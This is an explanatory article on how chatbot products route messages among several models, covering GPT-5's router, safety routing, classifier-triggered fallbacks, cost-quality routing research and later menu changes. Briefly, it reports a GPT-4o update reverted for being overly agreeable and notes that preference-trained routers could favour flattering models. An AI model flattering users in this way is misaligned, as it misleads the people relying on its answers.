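# Automatic routing among several models behind one chatbot name

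## What does it mean for one chatbot name to cover several models?

Automatic routing means that a company offers a chatbot under one name while software chooses which of several AI models answers each message. OpenAI brought it to a mass audience on 7 August 2025, when GPT-5 became the default in ChatGPT. OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), described a "unified system" with a fast model for most questions, a slower one for hard questions, and a component that chooses between them in real time. The programmer Simon Willison, in *GPT-5* (2025), called it "a weird hybrid that switches between different models". Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, does something similar for other reasons. Its 2026 models come with automatic checks, and when a check flags a request, a different Claude model may answer it.

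### The parts and their names

A model, such as gpt-5-thinking, is one trained network. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The weights then stay fixed, so a tester can repeat the same questions on the same network. A product, such as ChatGPT, is what people use under one name. It consists of one or more models, the interface, the automatic checks and the standing instructions that the company places before every conversation. In January 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by rewriting its standing instructions. Rewriting the instructions changed the product without changing the model's weights.

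Policy writers usually call the product an "AI system". *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model consists of trained parameters and architecture, and that a system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface. A system can contain several models under this proposal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines a system as combining "one or more AI models" with other components. Sun and colleagues collected more than 80 definitions from governments, standards bodies and similar institutions, and found that the line between model and system was often ambiguous. Where the line falls can affect legal responsibility. When a Chinese court convicted the developers of the AlienChat app of producing obscene material, it placed the fault with the system's developer rather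 than the underlying model, because components around the model had elicited the output.

Some models answer at once, while reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length first. The extra work doesn't help with naming the capital of Australia, but it may help a lot with a seating plan for forty guests, some of whom can't sit together. The router is the component that decides which model answers a message, and GPT-5's router mainly had to tell these two kinds of question apart. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card calls the fast model gpt-5-main and the reasoning model gpt-5-thinking. Each had a smaller "mini" version in reserve, so the one name in ChatGPT covered four models.

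Reasoning effort is how long a model thinks before answering. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), a study of AI advice in medicine, raising it means giving the model a larger computation budget before it responds. The model's weights are the same at "low" and "high" effort.

A classifier is a small automated system that labels a message or an answer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes classifiers that detect when someone asks Fable 5, one of the company's most capable models, for restricted help with biology. They should let through a question about one's own lab results but not a request in molecular design. Classifiers and routers can also be trained, but they don't write any of the answer.

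A system card is a document in which a developer reports its safety tests of a release. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), a paper on system cards, treats the model card, which describes a single model, as one part of the system card, alongside evaluation results and known weaknesses. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 focuses on gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main and puts evaluations of the other models in an appendix, although the name "system card" suggests an account of the whole product.

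### One message, from the text box to the answer

Suppose a subscriber wants to know how chemists got from snake venom to captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. The path shown here for her question combines points that OpenAI and Anthropic describe separately, and a single product may not contain them all.

1. Before she types anything, her plan and her menu choice fix a starting model. The label on the menu need not be the model's own name. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a help page from the autumn of 2026, choosing "GPT-6" runs a model called GPT-6 Sol at the thinking levels from Instant to Extra High, and a different model, GPT-6 Astra, at the level called Pro.

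2. The product checks her remaining allowance. If she has used it up, another model may take the message.

3. Where there is a router, it now selects. GPT-5's router took account of the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and any explicit wish, such as the phrase "think hard about this". Her question might stay with the fast model. A request to compare the chemistry of captopril with that of five later drugs might not.

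4. A check for sensitive content can overrule the earlier selection. If she adds that the diagnosis has left her in despair, the message may go to whichever model the company prefers for people in distress.

5. Classifiers look for misuse. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, they run on every request and cover everything the model reads, including memory, files and search results. A paper on toxins that she attached could therefore set off a block even if her own words would not. The product then runs the request again on another model.

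6. Even once the answer has begun to appear, the model can change, because a block can come midway. Speech adds a further case. Since 9 September 2026 OpenAI has let ChatGPT Voice use GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra when it needs to search or to reason through a harder question, so two models may contribute to one spoken reply.

7. The switch can outlast the message. After a block on Fable 5, Anthropic leaves the menu on the replacement model for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it back, and her next question starts from there.

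Programmers avoid most of this when they use the same models through an API, which lets other software call them. OpenAI has developers name the model in the request, and Anthropic switches models for API customers only if they have configured it. Researchers who use an API therefore get results for a named model, while the public mostly uses the chatbot.

### Why the model changes

Four kinds of event cause a switch, and they send messages to different models. A question that looks hard goes to a model that reasons for longer. This is the reason for switching that OpenAI advertised with GPT-5, and users can trigger the switch deliberately by asking for careful thought.

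When a conversation involves sensitive content, the user's choice no longer determines which model answers. OpenAI at first sent the parts of a conversation that showed signs of acute distress to reasoning models. In October 2025 it began sending them to an updated version of its fast model, GPT-5 Instant, which OpenAI said now handled such questions just as well. This practice, usually called safety routing, applied both to people who had left the product on automatic and to people who had picked another non-reasoning model themselves. Whether it sends them to a slower or a faster model depends on which one the company currently trusts with the subject.

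When a safeguard blocks the first model from answering a message, a less capable model answers instead. This switch is called a fallback, from the origin model to the destination model. Anthropic sends biology requests that Fable 5's classifiers block to Opus 5, and blocked requests about offensive cybersecurity to Opus 4.8. The destination is deliberately weaker because a less capable model offers less help to someone planning harm. A model can be the destination in one conversation and the origin in another. Opus 5, for example, also passes some cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

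Usage limits also produce fallbacks, in this case to control costs, and they did so before GPT-5 had a router. In May 2025 OpenAI made GPT-4.1 mini the fallback for free users who had used up their GPT-4o allowance. When GPT-5 launched, according to BGR's *GPT-5 Is Available For Free To All ChatGPT Accounts*, free users had 10 messages every five hours and Plus subscribers had 80 every three hours before GPT-5 mini took over. OpenAI later gave Plus and Go subscribers 160 messages with GPT-5.5 every three hours before switching them to a mini version. The fallback may be a model that users cannot choose themselves. In March 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.4 mini the fallback for paying users of GPT-5.4 Thinking but left it off their menu.

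A switch can lead to a stronger, weaker or merely different model, so a user who knows only that a switch happened can conclude little about whether the answer got better.

Two people can also get different models under one name, without any switching, because they are on different plans. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI gave Free and Go users of ChatGPT GPT-5.6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest model in the GPT-5.6 family, even when they pressed "Think" for a harder question. Plus subscribers with GPT-6 on their menu got GPT-6 Sol, and Pro subscribers could also choose GPT-6 Astra. During the GPT-5.5 period, OpenAI also let administrators of Enterprise and Edu workspaces send reasoning requests from the automatic mode to a smaller model, Thinking mini. New models reach accounts in waves, so even two people on the same plan may get different models for some weeks.

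### Routing, reasoning effort and replacement

A switch to a reasoning model is easy to mistake for an increase in reasoning effort, because both produce a pause and then a more thorough answer. Only the switch changes the weights. Willison noted at launch that the API offered GPT-5 as three models (regular, mini and nano), each with four reasoning levels. That makes twelve combinations but only three networks to test.

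ChatGPT has used both mechanisms. In August 2025, it gave hard questions extra thinking by switching from gpt-5-main to gpt-5-thinking, a separate model. A year later, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits*, it could still add reasoning automatically when the user had selected Instant. But GPT-6 Sol powers every GPT-6 level from Instant to Extra High, so presumably the same model just thinks for longer. Labels don't reliably show whether the model has changed. According to OpenAI's system card, the "pro" version of GPT-5 was gpt-5-thinking running with more parallel computation. GPT-6 Pro runs on Astra, a different model from Sol.

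Routing raises the question of which model was tested, while changing how long a single model thinks does not. When OpenAI released o3-pro, a version of its o3 model that thinks for longer, in June 2025, it referred readers to the existing o3 system card for safety details because both used the same underlying model. That reasoning is fair up to a point, but a model can behave differently when it thinks for longer, so a test result needs its setting stated. Those settings can also change. OpenAI ran its launch benchmarks of GPT-5 at high effort, which it called the upper bound of what a ChatGPT user might experience. In January 2026 it shortened the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking at two levels and, by mistake, at a third, which it restored on 4 February. A tester who has the model can repeat the test at any of these settings. But if a message went to gpt-5-thinking-mini instead, results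 for gpt-5-thinking concern a different network, and retesting gpt-5-thinking at another effort level won't produce results for the model that answered.

A developer can also replace the model behind a name for everyone. OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and reverted the update four days later because the model had become overly agreeable, keeping the same name throughout. When the company retired the GPT-5.1 models in March 2026, old conversations with them continued on newer ones. Replacement can make it unclear which version a test covered, but a date is usually enough to identify it. For example, the release notes show which version of GPT-4o was in use on 27 April 2025, and the answer holds for nearly every user. Under routing a date is not enough, because two messages sent a minute apart by the same person can reach different models.

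A figure published under one chatbot name may describe only one of the models behind it. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it reported that, with web search on, GPT-5's responses were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error, and "when thinking" about 80% less likely than o3's. OpenAI lists GPT-4o and o3 as the predecessors of gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking respectively, so each figure apparently belongs to a different model, though both appear under the name GPT-5. It can be similarly unclear whether a safety claim describes one model, several, or the product people use. Even a user who knows which model a figure describes can't apply it to a reply without knowing which model wrote that reply. Anthropic labels the reply after a fallback, but TechRadar's *ChatGPT might not be using the model you think* warned ChatGPT users that "you might not even be told".

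## How does a router choose which model answers?

A router weighs how good each model's answer is likely to be against what the answer costs. If a company sent every message to its strongest model, it would pay for long reasoning about the capital of Australia. If it sent everything to the fast model, hard questions would get poor answers. Much of the research on routing uses some version of one rule: pick the model m with the highest value of

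q_m(x) − λc_m

Here x is the message, q_m(x) is the predicted quality of model m's answer to it, c_m is the cost of using that model, and λ (lambda) is the weight put on cost.

Suppose a company wants the highest average answer quality it can get for a fixed average cost per message. In *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024) proved that the company should apply this rule to each message, with λ set so that the average cost just meets the budget. A tighter budget means a higher λ. Quality can be accuracy, user preference or anything else the company can measure, and cost can be money or waiting time.

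### A worked example

For example, a router might choose between a fast model that costs 1 unit per answer and a strong model that costs 10. On easy questions, the fast model scores 0.95 for quality and the strong model scores 0.96, so the strong model adds almost nothing. On hard questions, the fast model scores 0.40 and the strong model scores 0.80.

| Question | λ | Fast model | Strong model | Choice |
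|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.02 | 0.95 − 0.02 = 0.93 | 0.96 − 0.20 = 0.76 | Fast |
| Hard | 0.02 | 0.40 − 0.02 = 0.38 | 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 | Strong |
| Easy | 0.05 | 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 | 0.96 − 0.50 = 0.46 | Fast |
| Hard | 0.05 | 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35 | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 | Fast |

When the weight λ rises from 0.02 to 0.05, the router sends hard questions to the fast model instead of the strong one. Suppose that quality is the chance of a correct answer and that 300 of every 1,000 messages are hard. At the lower weight, users get about 905 correct answers and the system uses 3,700 units. Using the strong model throughout would give them 912 and use 10,000 units, so routing saves 6,300 units and loses only about 7 correct answers. At the higher weight, users get 785 correct answers and the system uses 1,000 units. A tester who examined the two models separately before and after the change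 in weight would miss this drop in quality, because neither model has changed.

The q in the rule is an estimate, and a bad estimate can send the message to the wrong model. If the router estimates the fast model's quality on a hard question as 0.70 instead of 0.40, the fast model has the highest score at λ = 0.02, 0.68 to 0.60, and the router chooses it. Dekoninck and colleagues found that errors in estimating cost matter less than errors in estimating quality, and that cost is easier to estimate.

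Two models can also tie, in which case choosing between them at random may be the best use of the budget. In an example from Dekoninck and colleagues, general questions go to one model 70% of the time and to the other model 30% of the time. A person who asks the same question twice could then get answers from two different models.

Some newer routers choose how much to spend as well as which model to use. *R2-Router* (2026) predicts each model's quality at several levels of cost and picks the best combination, so two messages may reach the same model with different budgets.

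### Predicting before there is an answer

A predictive router chooses a model before any model starts writing, and only the chosen model writes an answer. The router typically converts the message into a list of numbers that represents its content, estimates from those numbers how well each model would do, and applies the rule to those estimates.

With two models, the router uses the strong one only if the expected gain in quality exceeds a threshold. The strong model in the example costs 9 units more, so the threshold is 9λ, which is 0.18 at the lower weight (λ = 0.02) and 0.45 at the higher one (λ = 0.05). Hard questions gain 0.40, so they go to the strong model only at the lower weight.

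Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024), in *RouteLLM*, built routers of this type to choose between GPT-4 and Mixtral 8x7B, a model that cost about a hundredth as much. For their main training data, they started with 80,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Few votes compared any particular pair of models, so the researchers sorted the models into ten tiers by rank and treated the top two tiers as strong and the third as weak. They trained the routers on the questions and the winners, without the answers. For a new question, the router estimates the probability that the strong model would win and sends the question to that model if the probability reaches a threshold.

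Trained on votes alone, the best of the four routers clearly beat random assignment on MT Bench, a set of 160 open-ended questions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all four performed at about chance level or worse. Ong and colleagues attributed this to how little the exam questions resembled the chats. They then added about 120,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4, at a cost of about $700. For MMLU, they instead added about 1,500 questions with known answers. Every router beat chance with the extra data.

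The paper measures savings against assigning questions to models at random. On MT Bench, the best router recovered half of the quality gap between Mixtral and GPT-4 while sending 13% of questions to GPT-4, compared with 49% under random assignment. The ratio of those percentages, 3.66, is the largest saving the paper reports. The ratio was 1.41 on MMLU and 1.49 on GSM8K. A company that had been sending every question to GPT-4 would have cut its bill by a larger factor, but its scores would have dropped to between 87% and 95% of GPT-4's. Running the routers added at most 0.4% to the cost of generating answers with GPT-4.

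### Trying the cheap model first

A cascade has the cheap model answer first and then checks the answer. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) tested a three-model version in *FrugalGPT*. One task was to classify financial headlines by what they implied for the price of gold: up, down, neutral or none.

1. GPT-J, a small and very cheap model, answers.

2. A still smaller scoring model reads the question and the answer and gives a score between 0 and 1 for how reliable the answer is. If the score is above 0.96, the answer stands.

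3. Otherwise a second inexpensive model, J1-L, answers, and its answer stands if it scores above 0.37.

4. If that fails too, GPT-4 answers, and nothing checks its answer.

The researchers trained the scoring model on questions with known answers. An optimiser then chose the models, their order and the thresholds to fit a budget.

The cascade matched the accuracy of the best single model while costing 98.3% less on the headlines ($0.60 against $33.10), 73.3% less on a legal task and 59.2% less on reading comprehension. The paper also reports an 80% saving on the headlines. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) notes that the 98% and 80% figures come from different settings of the same system. At the more expensive setting, the cascade was 1.5% more accurate than GPT-4. It could beat GPT-4 because on about 6% of the headlines GPT-4 was wrong and a cheap model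 was right.

All three tasks have known answers to check against, and Chen and colleagues warn that the training examples must resemble the questions the cascade will receive. People ask chatbots for help with everything from tax forms to wedding speeches, so the 98% figure is a poor guide to how much a chat company could save.

A cascade also costs more when the cheap model's answer is rejected, because both models have to run. *Large Language Model Cascades with Mixture of Thoughts Representations for Cost-efficient Reasoning* (2023) calculates the total cost as the cheap model's cost plus the cost of the check, plus the strong model's cost if the check rejects the first answer. If the cheap model costs 1 per message and the strong model costs 10, a message that escalates costs 11 before counting the check. If more than nine in ten messages escalate, the cascade costs more than sending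 every message to the strong model. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) notes that small models often fail on complex tasks. A cascade therefore saves less on those tasks. The user may also have to wait for both models to run.

One way to check an answer, described in *Pay for Hints, Not Answers*, needs no trained scorer. The router collects several answers and escalates if they disagree. But checks also cost money, and published savings may not include that cost. For example, *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* cites a reported 60% saving that does not appear to include the cost of the model that scored the answers.

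A cascade tends to beat a predictive router when quality is much easier to judge after an answer exists than before. Dekoninck and colleagues compared the two designs with a score that averages quality over a range of budgets. On programming tasks, they let the cascade check each answer against the real test cases, and with ten models it scored 53 to the predictive router's 40. On a mixture of mathematics and coding questions, they gave the system the name of each question's dataset, and the predictive router won 58 to 53. A chatbot would rarely have either kind of information. The researchers also built a combined design, which can start with any model and move on to any other. With rougher estimates of quality, it beat the alternatives by at most 1.2%.

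### What larger comparisons found

Researchers who invent a router usually choose the models and questions used to test it. *LLMRank* (2025), for example, reports a router that came within 1.8% of GPT-4's quality at nearly a twelfth of the cost, but that version of GPT-4 dates from November 2023. Larger studies have since run many routers through the same tests, with less favorable results.

*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten routing methods using nearly 400,000 answers from 33 models on 21 datasets. It compared each method with the single model that had the best average score, and with an "oracle" that picks, in hindsight, a model that answered correctly. Different models excelled at different subjects, so routing had room to improve on any single model. Yet the leading methods scored about the same, including one that mainly groups similar questions and doesn't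 train a neural network. Several recent methods, including the commercial service OpenRouter, neither beat the best single model nor reliably saved money without losing accuracy.

The leading routers did roughly as well as a rule that assigns one model to each dataset, which suggests that they mostly sort questions by subject. They were much worse at finding the few models that could answer a difficult question. On 410 questions that at most three of the 20 small models answered correctly, two of the best routers picked a model with the correct answer about a quarter of the time. Some of the gap to the oracle may be luck, since one of the 20 models can answer correctly by chance, which no router could predict.

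*LLMRouter* (2026) reports more favorable results for routing. In its tests, trained routers did better than always using the largest model, which cost the most and gave only mediocre quality. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' finding, because they compared routers with the best model, which need not be the largest.

*RouterArena* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 systems on 8,400 questions in 44 categories. It combined accuracy and cost into one score, and varying the weight on cost changed the ranking considerably. The systems included Azure-Router, Microsoft's commercial router, and two routers from academic research, MIRT-BERT and RouterDC.

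| System | Correct answers | Cost per 1,000 questions | Rank if accuracy counts 100 times as much as cost | Rank if 10 times | Rank if equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | $14.02 | 1 | 5 | 12 |
| Azure-Router | 68.1% | $0.54 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| MIRT-BERT | 66.9% | $0.15 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| RouterDC | 32.0% | $0.07 | 12 | 12 | 7 |

When cost counts as much as accuracy, RouterDC ranks above GPT-5 despite answering only a third of the questions correctly. In *LLMRouter*, by contrast, the same method came first on general language tasks when only quality counted and tenth of eleven when cost weighed most. A router's rank in one study is therefore weak evidence of how it would do with other models and questions.

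The GPT-5 row probably shows how the thinking model scored on its own, without ChatGPT's router. Lu and colleagues present GPT-5 as a family of models with a built-in router, but they also list plain gpt-5 as a single model with a score of 74.04%, almost the same as in the GPT-5 row. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), developers can access the thinking model directly through the API.

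Every router in the study fell short of the best achievable accuracy, and the most common waste was using a large model where a small one would have been enough. Two research routers cut costs by roughly 35% compared with always using their own best model, while losing less than 2% in accuracy. That saving is far below 98%, but it would still be a lot of money for a company with hundreds of millions of users. Lu and colleagues also found that rewording a question often changed which model a router chose.

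### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-5's router

ChatGPT seems to use a predictive router, based on the short description OpenAI published at launch, which is the main source on it. The inputs OpenAI listed, such as a conversation's complexity and the user's stated intent, can all be judged before any model answers, and OpenAI mentioned no check on a finished answer.

Cost is not among the listed inputs, but OpenAI's router probably gives some weight to cost or speed. With λ at zero, the router in the worked example would send even the easy questions to the strong model, which scores 0.96 against 0.95 on them. Yet OpenAI's fast model answered most questions.

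OpenAI trained the router continuously on what it called "real signals": when users switched models, how often they preferred a response, and measured correctness. A switch shows that the user wanted a different model, but not why. Someone who moves from the fast model to GPT-5 Thinking may have spotted a mistake, while someone who moves the other way may just be tired of waiting. Training on the second kind of switch would favour speed even if the slow answer was right. At launch, OpenAI offered GPT-5 Thinking in the menu to paying users, so the switching data presumably reflects their habits more than those of free users.

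Preference rates are flawed in a different way, because people may like an answer for agreeing with them. OpenAI acknowledged that reducing sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree, can lower user satisfaction. Training on preferences could therefore push a router towards the more flattering model. This effect could only be small with GPT-5, because its fast and reasoning models scored similarly on OpenAI's sycophancy test, at 0.052 and 0.040 respectively, where lower is better.

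Errors that users don't notice are probably a bigger problem. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the fast model was right 46% of the time without web search and the reasoning model 55%. A wrong date can look as convincing as a right one, and if the user accepts it, their behaviour won't show that the other model would have done better.

Measured correctness can make up for this where someone can check the answer. Ong and colleagues' 1,500 exam questions with known answers made up less than 2% of the training data but raised all four routers clearly above chance on MMLU, which suggests that even a little measured correctness helps. A letter of condolence has no answer key, so for messages like that a router has to rely mostly on user behaviour. OpenAI's launch post does not explain how the company measured correctness or how much each signal counted.

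The post also leaves out the router's internal design, any weight it gives to cost, the share of messages that went to each model and how often the router chose badly. The system card's introduction repeats the description almost word for word. Because the router was trained continuously, the model chosen for a given message could change without a new model or an announcement. An outsider with access to both models and a large set of real messages could measure how well each model answered them, but could not work out from this description which model ChatGPT would have used.

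## What did OpenAI's router do in ChatGPT, and what became of it?

For four months in 2025, a router chose between a fast model and a reasoning model for all ChatGPT users. OpenAI then withdrew it from the free plan and from Go, the cheapest paid plan, and later moved it into the settings on other plans. By August 2026, Plus and Pro subscribers had a model that could give both quick and slow answers, so there was little need for a router.

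### The launch and the protest

OpenAI meant the router to replace ChatGPT's menu of models. In the summer of 2025 a paying subscriber had to choose among names such as GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and know that the last two were reasoning models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written on X in February that the company hated this menu as much as its users did. On 7 August OpenAI replaced the menu with GPT-5 and removed the older models. When Apple released iOS 26, according to 9to5Mac, the questions that Siri and other Apple features send to ChatGPT also moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

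Altman wrote on 8 August that the router, which he called the "autoswitcher", had been out of action for part of the previous day, its first, and that this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". He didn't say where messages went in the meantime, but the effect suggests that hard questions were going to the fast model. Complaints from those hours are therefore poor evidence about gpt-5-thinking, which may not have written the answers in question. Altman added that OpenAI was adjusting the router's "decision boundary", presumably the point at which it switches to the reasoning model.

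Repairing the router could not have ended the protest, because much of it was about GPT-5's answers and the loss of GPT-4o. Some users found the new answers colder and asked for GPT-4o back, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT se renueva* (2026). The router chose only among GPT-5 models, so even a perfect one would never have sent anybody to GPT-4o. Altman promised on 8 August that Plus subscribers could choose GPT-4o again, and within a week of the launch it was available again to all paying users. Free users did not get it back.

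Less than a week after trying to abolish the model menu, OpenAI also split GPT-5 into three menu choices. Auto left the decision to the router, Fast always used the fast model, and Thinking always used the reasoning model. Altman expected most people to want Auto. Paying users had GPT-4o in the menu too, and could turn on a setting that showed older models such as o3.

### How many people the router moved to reasoning

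On 10 August, Altman published the only figures on the router's effect that OpenAI has made widely known. He wrote that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus users from 7% to 24%.

These figures count people, not messages, so the 7% can't be read as the share of questions that the router judged to be hard. If every free user sends ten messages a day, and the reasoning model answers one of the ten for each person in the 7%, it answers 0.7% of all free users' messages. If it answers five of the ten, the share is 3.5%. Altman's post doesn't give enough information to tell which is closer to the truth.

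The router probably caused most of the rise among free users. Before GPT-5, they reached a reasoning model only by asking for one, and fewer than one in a hundred did so on a given day. The router's effect on Plus subscribers is less clear, because they could also pick GPT-5 Thinking themselves and OpenAI was raising their limits at the time. Both figures come from the first days after a heavily publicised launch, including the day of the breakdown. They show that more people were using reasoning models, but not how often the slower answer was better or how often people would have preferred the quick one.

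### The withdrawal from the free plans

OpenAI removed automatic switching for Free and Go users on 11 December 2025, the day it released GPT-5.2. It announced the change in its release notes, and the retailer Croma reproduced the notice in a blog post, *ChatGPT Free and Go tiers now use the fastest models by default*. ChatGPT had previously sent some questions to the Thinking model when it "determined it might help". Free users would now get GPT-5.2 Instant by default but could still select Thinking manually.

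The only reason given in the notice was "to maximise choice". This explains little, because free users could already ask for reasoning before December, and the change removed the option of letting the software decide.

WIRED reported other reasons that month. Reasoning models cost OpenAI more to run, and the router had sent many more free users to them. These models can also take minutes to answer a hard question, and most consumers would rather not wait, even for a better answer. A source familiar with the matter told the magazine that the router had hurt ChatGPT's daily active user count, which the company watches closely.

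The claim about daily users comes from one unnamed person, and OpenAI has published no numbers to confirm it. The explanation based on cost is less doubtful, since free users pay no subscription to cover the extra computation. The two explanations fit together because the selection rule from the previous section counts both money and waiting time against a model. Ending the switching is equivalent to giving these two factors more weight until the rule never picks the reasoning model unless the user asks for it.

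If free users behaved as they had before August, few of them asked for a reasoning model, but OpenAI has not published a later figure. According to OpenAI, from 18 March 2026 the "Thinking" entry in the free menu ran GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model that paying users got only as a fallback.

### What paying users kept

Paying users kept the router, but it gradually became less visible to them. GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, came as an Instant model and a Thinking model, and a mode called GPT-5.1 Auto chose between them. The Instant model could also automatically reason briefly before answering a harder question.

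In March 2026 OpenAI rearranged the menu and moved automatic switching into the settings. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, a help page from June, users could choose Instant, Thinking or Pro, but ChatGPT could pass a complex request from Instant to Thinking unless the user turned switching off under "Configure" in the menu. The name "Instant" read like a single model and, unlike "Auto", didn't tell people that the software could choose for them. The page doesn't limit the switching to paid plans, so it is unclear whether free users had got it back.

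A message that the router sent to GPT-5.5 Thinking did not get quite the same treatment as one that the user sent there by hand:

- It did not count towards the user's limit for Thinking. Go users, for example, had only 10 such messages every five hours if they selected Thinking themselves.
- It did not get Thinking's larger context window, which is the amount of text that a model can take into account at once. Plus users had a window of 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) with Instant and 256,000 with Thinking, but the larger one applied only if they had selected Thinking themselves.

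The difference in context window size could matter more than the difference in model. If a tenant pasted in a long lease and asked which clauses conflicted, the router might have sent the question to the reasoning model, but with a smaller context window than if he had picked Thinking from the menu.

Large organisations kept Auto as a visible choice. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu*, administrators could redirect Auto to Thinking mini only if their organisation was an Enterprise customer on flexible pricing, a plan in which customers pay for heavier use in credits. Thinking mini used no credits. Employees could still select the full Thinking model manually if their workspace had it.

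### The slider, and the menus of autumn 2026

On 6 August 2026 OpenAI gave Plus and Pro subscribers a slider that sets how much ChatGPT thinks about each question. The same update brought a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol. MacRumors (2026) reported that quick and slow answers now had a more consistent tone, so that switching between them would not feel like changing models. Free and Go users got a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and unlimited text chats. A "Think" button for harder questions followed about a week later.

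The Decoder doubted that the slider would help. It argued that users had largely ignored the old menu, and that choosing the right model had probably mattered far more than choosing among five levels of thinking. Altman's figures from August 2025 support the point about the menu. When people had to select reasoning themselves, 93% of Plus subscribers did not use it on a given day, although they were paying for access.

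GPT-6 arrived in the Chat part of ChatGPT on 7 October, with Sol at the ordinary thinking levels and Astra at Pro. On 23 November OpenAI began replacing GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.2. Mynavi News' *ChatGPTに「GPT-6.2」が登場。画像理解やWeb検索、複雑な指示への追従性を強化* (2026) describes the new model as GPT-6.2 Sol optimised for everyday conversation. GPT-6 stayed on the menu. The table shows what OpenAI listed in late November for accounts that had received the update.

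| Level | Free and Go | Plus | Pro, Business and Enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-6.2 | GPT-6.2 |
| Think button | GPT-5.6 Luna | – | – |
| Medium and High | – | GPT-6.2 | GPT-6.2 |
| Extra High | – | – | GPT-6.2 |
| Pro | – | – | GPT-6 Astra |

There was no GPT-6.2 Pro, so subscribers who wanted the more powerful Pro model had to go back to version 6 by opening a menu entry called "Latest" and choosing "6 Pro".

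The model behind the "Latest" menu option changes over time, so people who left it selected moved from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 and then to GPT-6.2 without choosing anything. These replacements can make a large difference. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 followed especially difficult instructions 62.5% of the time and GPT-6.2 did so 78.1% of the time, while the score for understanding images rose from 47.4% to 71.7%. Exame's *ChatGPT fica melhor em ler fotos e comparar preços com GPT-6.2 Sol* (2026) cautions that such company results don't guarantee the same performance on a particular photo or conversation.

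One model name can also cover two versions. OpenAI optimised the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol for everyday chats and offered it only in Chat. Work and Codex, the parts of ChatGPT for longer tasks and for programming, kept the earlier version under the same name. OpenAI did the same with GPT-6.2 Sol in November. If the weights differ, as the word "version" suggests, "GPT-6.2 Sol" refers to two models, and a result from Codex may not hold for Chat.

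OpenAI's documents conflict on which model free users have. The *ChatGPT release notes* for 7 October say that Free and Go users would get GPT-6 Luna starting the next day. The models help page instead named GPT-5.6 Luna, both at the end of October and in late November. Some of the page's wording dates from August, such as the statement that Luna "is becoming" the default. But the page also names GPT-5.6 Luna when explaining how the GPT-6 rollout affects existing menu choices, and OpenAI must have written that part after GPT-6 appeared. The release notes contain no correction up to 30 October, and the announcement of GPT-6.2 left out Free and Go. The evidence for GPT-5.6 Luna is stronger, because the help page is later and repeats the name several times. A delayed or partial rollout of GPT-6 Luna would be consistent with both documents.

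### Switches at usage limits

In late 2026, running out of an allowance could still change the model, and the replacement could come from the previous generation. When subscribers on the $200 Pro plan used up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro, the most powerful model in Chat, ChatGPT automatically switched them to GPT-5.6 Thinking at the Medium level, even though GPT-6.2 was on the same menu. GPT-5.6 Sol Pro was closer to GPT-6 Pro, but subscribers had to select it themselves.

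That fallback will need a replacement soon, because OpenAI has announced that it will retire GPT-5.6 Sol from ChatGPT on 23 December 2026. Infobae counted hundreds of posts on X and Reddit asking it not to, some from people who find that GPT-6 shortens texts too much and loses nuance. Blake (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* that users called the change "painful". As with GPT-4o in 2025, users object to losing a particular model, and their objection has little to do with how the software selects among the rest.

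For the Thinking levels, OpenAI's help page says that ChatGPT "may continue with another available model" once a user reaches the limit, but it doesn't name the model. Free users no longer drop to a mini version in everyday text chats, which are now unlimited. OpenAI can presumably afford this because Luna is cheap to run.

OpenAI has also removed some of these switches. Since 9 September 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*, Plus and Pro subscribers no longer move to a mini voice model when they reach their limit for spoken conversation. Go users got the mini model from the start. If an Enterprise administrator withdrew access to GPT-5.5 during a conversation, ChatGPT blocked the next message and prompted the user to try another model, which interrupted the work but made it clear that something had changed.

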